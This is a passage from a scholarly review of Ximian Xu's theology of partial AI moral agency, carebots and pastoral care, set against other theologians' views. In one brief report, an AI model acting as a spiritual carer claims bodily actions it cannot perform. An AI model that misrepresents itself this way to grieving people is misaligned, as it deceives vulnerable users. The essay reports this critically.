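Because artificial agency is partial, churches should also recognise that carebots cannot meet every personal need. Xu borrows a method from Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist of care robots. She wants designers to consider the setting, the users' needs, the task and the robot's abilities, and to build in four values from care ethics: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. They should then compare the care people receive with the robot to the care they received without it. Xu would add hope to these values. A church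 could ask whether people hold more firmly to the hope of God's faithfulness and deliverance after it introduces a carebot. This is his most useful proposal, because it gives churches a question they could investigate without deciding whether the carebot is a moral agent.

The last principle is that ministers stay responsible. Xu cites a 2006 article on robots in aged care by Linda Sparrow and Robert Sparrow, who later invented Adam. They argue that sometimes the only fitting response to another person's suffering is to acknowledge that we share their frailties, as when a friend's pain moves us to tears. A machine without those frailties cannot respond this way. The Sparrows leave open whether a human-level carebot is possible, but Xu doubts that a silicon-based system could ever share human mortality.

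*Relating to AI in Spiritual Care* describes a small Dutch-language experiment from December 2025 that illustrates the Sparrows' point. The researchers asked four AI models to act as spiritual carers for someone keeping vigil beside a dying father. The models were fairly good at giving information and reassurance. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also wrote, "I move a little closer and take my time before I reply", although it had no body. Newer models have since replaced all four, but a better chatbot still could not be physically present at the bedside.

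Xu also draws this principle from Amy Michelle DeBaets, who holds that Christian love is mutual. Carebots should therefore support relationships between people and never be anyone's only caregiver. Xu says this mutual love closes the responsibility gap. DeBaets and the Sparrows give good reasons for a human to be present. But suppose a carebot gives a suicidal man bad advice while the minister is asleep. Love may lead the minister to accept responsibility, but it does not give the minister control over what the carebot wrote.

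### Stoddart on delegation

Eric Stoddart, a practical theologian at St Andrews, published an article on the same subject directly after Xu's in the same issue. Both had already taken part in a workshop on the question in Edinburgh in November 2022, with Xu as convenor and Stoddart as one of three speakers (University of Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence in Christian Pastoral Care*, 2022). According to Thomason's *Reverend Roboto* (2023), Stoddart retold the parable of the Good Samaritan there with a drone from a subscription rescue service called "Samaritans R Us". He asked whether the drone's help was compassion, and what to think if a passing Samaritan had called the service.

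Stoddart (2023), in *Artificial pastoral care*, rules out artificial care but allows for AI-assisted care. He rejects the transhumanist claim that mental processes could run equally well on any material, and he thinks pastoral carers should embrace their own finitude. He also distinguishes judgement from reasoning with probabilities, and wants judgement to remain social. At the workshop he had connected judgement with mortality, saying that only someone for whom contingency and death are real can make a compassionate decision.

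Stoddart and Xu agree that carers need to be mortal, that AI can help them, and that they must not use it to avoid caring. But Xu calls a carebot an "ectypal caregiver" with a partial moral agency of its own, whereas Stoddart holds that only the human being cares. Stoddart also has a simpler account of why the human stays responsible. According to Thomason, he told the workshop that whoever delegates care retains responsibility for it. This at least identifies the responsible person. It does not give that person control over what the system does next, but people can be at fault for delegating something they should have done themselves.

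### How recent uses of AI measure up

Specialists in spiritual care have reached conclusions much like Xu's. Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, surveyed an international panel, most of them chaplains, in two rounds, and 83 completed the second. About 95% of those who answered agreed that AI can help with administrative and routine tasks, but only 42% thought it could help with direct patient engagement. About 95% wanted a human to have final responsibility, though the statement they endorsed, like Xu's account, does not specify which human. They agreed less about the reasons. While 87% would bar AI from performing sacraments or leading rituals, the panel reached no consensus that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. These opinions come from a hand-picked panel and are not evidence about what helps patients, but they suggest that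 people can accept Xu's practical advice without his theology.

Screening is one use that fits his first principle well. *Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models* found that language models can screen nursing records for spiritual pain and miss few cases. If a hospital sends a chaplain to the patients the model flags, the software leads to more care from people.

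A research project in the United States would have fared worse under Xu's principles. It planned to use AI chaplain avatars instead of human chaplains to help emergency trauma nurses with moral injury, the distress of having violated one's own deepest values. Aaron Fuller, a Lutheran chaplain and co-investigator, writes in ELCA's *There's an App for That* that the project stopped indefinitely after he and other chaplains raised concerns. The designers could explain how they would protect confidentiality and adapt the avatar to a nurse's faith, but they couldn't adequately answer questions about individual morality and differing beliefs. Xu's second principle covers this case because a nurse's guilt over a patient is deeply personal.

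The case of Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, is harder to judge. He has made an AI "twin" of himself from his sermons, books and social media posts. Members of his church use it when he is away or they are too embarrassed to ask him something, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Vallejo pastor creates AI version of himself to help preach* (2026). Lester says AI lets him spend twenty minutes on a hospital visit instead of five. The twin keeps to subjects he knows about, and if someone mentions suicide or abuse, it tells them to call the pastor.

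A purer ectype of a minister would be hard to find, and the longer hospital visits are just what Xu hoped for. Lester's responsibility is also unusually clear, because he supplied the material, wrote the instructions and offered the twin to the public. *Your Congregation Does Not Need a Second You* (Levenstrong, 2026), a critical essay by another pastor, adds details from a *New York Times* profile. One person talked with the twin until dawn about whether living as a woman rather than a man would make salvation impossible. Lester read the transcript the next morning and said that the twin had answered exactly as he would have. He therefore took responsibility only after the conversation was over, and he missed whatever he might have learned as a carer by having it himself.

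Van Wynsberghe's comparison could favor the twin or count against it. A member with an embarrassing question may get help from the twin that she would never have asked for in person. But after one service, Lester shook a young woman's hand, then watched her walk to her car and start chatting with the twin while he stood ten feet away. Levenstrong thinks lonely people need the person three chairs down more than they need another copy of the pastor. He also reports that the twin tells strangers, in the first person, about Lester's suicide attempt. By the Sparrows' standard, this is the worst thing about the twin, because it claims a frailty that only Lester has.

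## How has the article been received, and how do other theologians answer its question?

The article has drawn little visible response. Web searches for its title, Xu's name and "ectypal" or "partial" moral agency turned up no sustained reply to the argument and no citations except Xu's own. Other scholars may well have cited it, since such searches can miss passing references that a citation index would list. Many others write about theology and AI, but not in response to Xu. *Imago Dei and artificial intelligence* (Hermanto, 2025) reviews some of the same literature, including Hefner and Floridi, but does not discuss Xu. It concludes that AI can only simulate personhood, because being a person depends on a relationship with God through Christ and the Holy Spirit.

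Xu's own citations of the article are brief. In *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024), he cites it in one footnote, as having shown that one can work out the moral status of machines from human morality without anthropocentrism. He has made more use of the idea of the ectype than of the article itself, and in doing so he has changed some of his positions.

### Delegated virtues

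The 2024 paper is about artificial moral advisors, AI systems that would help people make moral decisions. (Xu abbreviates the term to "AMA", which he had used a year earlier for artificial moral agents.) Some philosophers proposed these advisors as an alternative to improving people's morals with drugs or other biomedical technology. In one design, the machine makes the decision. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed another, which monitors the user for biases and recommends actions based on the user's own values. Xu prefers a third, the "Socratic" advisor of Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which asks questions and leaves the decision to the user. It might point out that two of the user's beliefs contradict each other, or that the user has slept too badly to judge well. Xu wrote that no such advisor existed yet, although by 2024 people could already instruct a chatbot to ask such questions.

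Xu uses Thomas Aquinas's account of virtue to judge whether such an advisor would be virtuous. For Aquinas, a virtue is a habit that has become second nature and disposes one of the soul's powers to act well. Xu finds three reasons why the advisor can't be as virtuous as a human being. Virtue belongs to a rational soul, and the machine has no mind. Virtue also directs a person towards God as the ultimate end, whereas the machine's purposes come from its designers and users. And God gives people faith, hope and charity, which no human standard can measure, while an AI system consists of measurable models. Xu concludes that the advisor has only "delegated virtues". Its designers give it detailed instructions about which questions to ask in which circumstances, and those instructions serve the purposes of human virtue.

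The argument from measurement establishes less than Xu needs. In a passage he quotes, Aquinas says that people can acquire some virtues by their own acts, namely those that aim at a good defined by human reason. A machine that can't receive faith or charity from God might still have these virtues. An honest atheist also lacks faith, so the argument separates believers from atheists as well as people from machines. Xu therefore has to rely mainly on the claim that the machine has no mind.

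That is awkward for Xu, because his 2023 article set aside the question of machine consciousness. It named Richard Spinello among those who reject artificial moral agency because machines lack human-level consciousness, and Kenneth Himma among those who defend it because machines might become conscious. In 2024 Xu cites both, but only to deny that AI could be a moral agent at the human level. Spinello holds that moral agency requires free will, and Xu now reports Himma as arguing that human-level artificial consciousness is impossible. But if all moral agency requires free will, a machine without free will does not have even "partial" moral agency.

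The word "delegated" also brings Xu closer to Johnson, since a delegate is as separate from the person who sends it as the "surrogate" Xu had objected to. Delegated virtue is easier to defend than partial agency, because a list of good questions could carry someone's delegated virtue without being any sort of agent. Xu would not welcome the comparison with a list, because he looks for virtue in the machine on the assumption that virtuous advice must come from a virtuous entity.

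He was more doubtful about moral advisors in *Growth or Decline* (2025), published in the same journal as the 2023 article. He argues that moral growth depends on hope and patience, which God gives by grace, and that the efficiency of AI is in tension with a patient moral life. He still finds a use for the advisor as a tool for bringing together one person who listens in silence and another who asks patiently, but the human listener now does much of the work he had earlier given to the machine. His second article in the journal that year, "Hope, Christian Morality, and the Ethics of Predictive AI", returned to hope, the value he had wanted to add to the evaluation of carebots.

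### From ectype to *imago hominis*

Xu's fullest treatment of the question is *The Digitalised Image of God*, which Routledge released in 2024 with a 2025 copyright date. Xu (2025) calls AI the *imago hominis*, the image of the human. The term is modelled on *imago Dei*, which makes it easy to see the chain of copies from God to humans to AI. In its summary, the publisher stresses a "radical distinction" between the two images.

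The name also leaves unclear how much of the human being AI copies. If Xu means "image" in Bavinck's strong sense, which includes the body, a language model is a strange candidate, because it resembles people in its use of words and little else. If he means something weaker, "image" has a different meaning for AI than for human beings, and what is true of God and human beings may not be true of human beings and AI.

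The book includes a chapter on the consciousness of the *imago hominis*, a subject Xu had previously left to others. Other chapters deal with AI in worship and with artificial companions. The chapter on moral agency, *Shall We Blame or Commend AI?*, is 33 pages long, nearly twice the length of the article. The article was muddled on the question in that title, whether a machine can itself bear responsibility.

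No independent scholarly review of the book has turned up either. The publisher prints four endorsements. Neil Messer, of Baylor University, calls Xu's ontology of AI "nuanced", and George Coghill, of the University of Aberdeen, thinks the book does a great service to the church. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and three of these four come from people with professional connections to Xu. Shannon Vallor was at Edinburgh when Xu worked there. Coghill is editing a handbook with him, according to ChinaSource's author page *Ximian Simeon Xu*. Jonas Kurlberg is an editor of another handbook, to which Xu has contributed a chapter. People in the field evidently think well of the book, but none of the endorsers tests its argument.

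### Copying fallen people

The 2023 article contains almost nothing about sin, which is surprising in a Reformed account of human morality. Xu describes people passing on their morality to machines as though that morality were sound. He corrects this in *The Digitalized Image of God and Corrupted Human Nature* (2025), an essay for the journal of ChinaSource. There he follows Augustine, who held that corruption disorders a good thing without destroying all the good in it. Fallen people are still God's image, though a distorted one, so virtue and vice exist together in them, and AI copies both.

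This improvement fits Bavinck's view of the fall and changes what a church should expect from a carebot. If a carebot extends its makers' care, it may also extend their favouritism. For instance, a chatbot trained on a minister's old emails might learn which members usually got long replies.

One of Xu's two examples is the algorithm that ranks posts in Facebook's news feed, which critics accused of dividing Americans during the 2020 presidential election. Xu thinks that users share the blame, because they prefer political news that protects them from opposing views, and the algorithm learns from their choices and gives them more of the same.

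The evidence for this is weaker than Xu suggests. He cites David Garcia's 2023 commentary in *Nature* on an experiment conducted on Facebook during that election. The researchers cut users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. A feed could still divide a society over many years, but this experiment is poor evidence that Facebook's did.

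The other example is ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that starts conversations unprompted. In 2023 its maker reported that 95% of users found it useful in reducing loneliness and improving their well-being. Xu counters with the finding that some users were annoyed by its frequent invitations to talk, and he cites Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey's warning that encouraging old people to treat a robot as a human companion deceives them and may infantilise them. He worries most that relatives may leave all the caring to the robot. That is a reasonable fear, but he offers no evidence that families with an ElliQ visit less often. If they do, the fault lies in how they use the robot, and not necessarily in the people who built it.

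Both examples complicate the idea of an archetype. In Xu's 2023 article, AI mainly reflects the people who made it. Xu now says it reflects the values of "its designers, providers, users, and other stakeholders". This is more realistic, but it makes it harder to say whom a system copies. It is also harder to say who is responsible for what the system does, since a Facebook user and a Meta engineer contribute to the feed in very different ways.

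Xu does not mention partial moral agency. He writes of values loaded into AI, a description Johnson could accept for her moral entities. He also gives the machine no part in putting things right. People can repent, and he ends the essay by asking how God's grace might enable *people* to perform the image of God with their ectype. If AI inherits vices that it can neither recognise nor repent of, it looks less like a partial moral agent than an instrument that somebody needs to correct.

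### The image as a motive

Xu's most recent book, *The Imago Dei* (2026), gives a new account of the human side of the comparison. He reviews four common interpretations of the image of God: a capacity such as reason, the task of looking after the earth, the ability to form relationships, and a destiny that Christ will fulfil. He finds none complete. In his view, the image signifies both the stories of God's dealings with people and the stories of people's ethical conduct towards others. It is also the "motivator" within the whole person, body and soul, for continuing these stories. He thinks this is true of atheists too.

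The book lists the 2023 article among its references and includes a case study of empathic AI, meaning systems designed to respond to people's feelings. In the introduction, Xu says that such AI extends people's ethical conduct towards others and does not substitute for people. He takes the idea of extension directly from the article. In 2023 he quoted Anne Foerst on why engineers model machines on themselves, but in the book he presents as a challenge her 1998 argument that the image of God, understood as a promise and performance of relationships, does not make human beings different in kind from robots.

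The idea of a motivator could help Xu explain why machines fail Hardalupas's condition of moral motivation. If the image of God is what motivates people to act well, and people cannot build it into anything, then Xu can argue that AI must remain a partial moral agent without relying on creation out of nothing. He would still have to show that nothing else could supply a moral motive. According to his Cambridge faculty profile, his next book will relate Christian virtue ethics to Confucian moral philosophy, in the hope of contributing to an international ethical framework for AI.

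### The Catholic denial

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, gives a much simpler answer than Xu's. It says in paragraph 39 that, between humans and machines, only humans are truly moral agents, because only they make free decisions and accept the consequences. The note describes human intelligence as rational, embodied, relational and open to truth, and artificial intelligence as performing tasks within a logical and mathematical framework.

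The Vatican and Xu disagree about whether AI has any moral agency at all, but in practice they agree that human beings are responsible. The Vatican's position on this is easier to defend, because it does not have to explain how a machine can be a moral agent and never be the one to blame. The Vatican also addresses more directly *which* human is responsible, since it asks for accountability at each stage at which people use AI to reach a decision. But its argument depends on a strong idea of freedom, and anyone who prefers Floridi and Sanders's weaker one will not find paragraph 39 persuasive.

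The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) gives Catholic teaching on AI greater authority because it comes from the pope himself. It is mainly about the ethics of technology, which it bases on a doctrine of what human beings are. In *Anglicanism, The Pope's Encyclical, and Artificial Intelligence*, the Anglican critic cadoyle traces the encyclical's theology to the "analogy of being", an account of how creatures mirror their Creator that Erich Przywara developed most clearly. The critic objects that the analogy treats a creature as a rung on a ladder, "when the creature is in truth a bush that burns".

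The objection may apply to Xu as well. His sequence of God, human being and AI looks much like a ladder, with each copy a step below its original. If the burning bush stands for God's presence in a creature, then a creature's worth does not depend on its place on the ladder, and it matters less how much of human agency a machine copies.

Reformed writers can also draw on Bavinck to deny that AI has moral agency. A passage on TaxProf Blog argues from his theology that AI is a human artefact, dependent on human meaning, data and intentions, and that it lacks a soul and moral agency. Xu would accept that AI is a human artefact and dependent in these ways, but he reaches a different conclusion about moral agency because he applies the distinction between archetype and ectype a second time, to people and their machines, which Bavinck never did.

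### An agent that someone could build

*Constructing an AI Moral Agent* (2025), a paper proposal for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, gives the opposite answer. It describes religious arguments against AI moral agency as technically flawed and ethically ineffective. Its targets include *Antiqua et Nova* and *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a book by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues. According to the proposal, the book holds that AI cannot have experience or authentic relationships because it cannot be conscious. The proposal objects that such arguments underestimate the technology and overestimate people, who regularly fall short of the ideals that philosophers set for them. It accepts that human dignity is real but calls it dangerous to base that dignity on a gap between people and AI that may turn out to be an illusion.

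The constructive part of *Constructing an AI Moral Agent* uses the psychologist Dan McAdams's account of the self, which has three layers. An *actor* responds to the present situation based on its dispositions and knowledge. An *agent* also has motives for changing the future. An *author* makes a story out of its past, which people learn to do only in adolescence and early adulthood. The paper argues that, since children become agents before they become authors, a machine would not need a life story to be an agent either.

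The proposal's test case is compassion, which would require a machine to recognise suffering, be disposed to relieve it, and do so competently without causing worse suffering. Under this proposal, current technology is enough for a moral actor of this kind, and near-future AI may acquire the motives that would make it an agent. Virtue ethics also requires a stable character, but a deep-learning system acquires stable dispositions in training, before anybody uses it. It could count as a subject, and not just a set of dispositions, if its model of the world included itself as something whose decisions affect the future.

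The 2025 proposal is more specific than anything in Xu's article, and it challenges his claim that AI's moral agency is permanently partial. The idea has a precedent in Graves's (2022) *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial Intelligence*, which described a moral AI system that people could plausibly build with the effort that goes into other major AI projects. Xu considers AI's agency partial because of where it comes from, whereas in the 2025 proposal agency depends on which features a system has, and engineers might be able to add any that are missing.

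The hard part is showing that a machine has a motive. A thermostat's model could include the thermostat, and training can make a system reliably act to reduce suffering, but Sparrow would ask whether any of this matters *to* the machine. Under the proposal, a motive to change moral outcomes is enough, at least for ethical theories that judge acts by their results. But the proposal gives no way to tell such a motive from a trained tendency to produce the right behaviour. Xu's 2026 account of the image of God as a motivator faces the same problem, since he would need to show that a motive of this kind is more than a reliable tendency to act well.

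### Dignity without a comparison

Jonathan Barlow, in Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* (2026), also calls AI *imago hominis*, but he uses the idea differently. He thinks much of the anxiety about AI comes from an error he calls "commensurability", which is putting human beings and machines on one scale, such as intelligence. Technologists do this when they predict that machines will overtake us, and some Christian critics accept the same scale when they try to prove that AI does not really understand, reason or create. Barlow expects machines to keep improving, so he grounds human dignity in the image of God, and ultimately in Christ, rather than in what machines can't yet do.

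Xu only partly treats humans and machines as commensurable. He says that God's creation and human making differ in kind, which puts people and machines on separate scales, but he also uses a single scale when he calls AI's moral agency "partial" and human agency "full". Barlow can drop the comparison because he is defending human dignity, which a more capable machine would not reduce. But dignity is different from moral agency, since a newborn baby has dignity and is not yet a moral agent. A church that accepts everything Barlow says about dignity would still have to decide whether its chatbot is any kind of moral agent.
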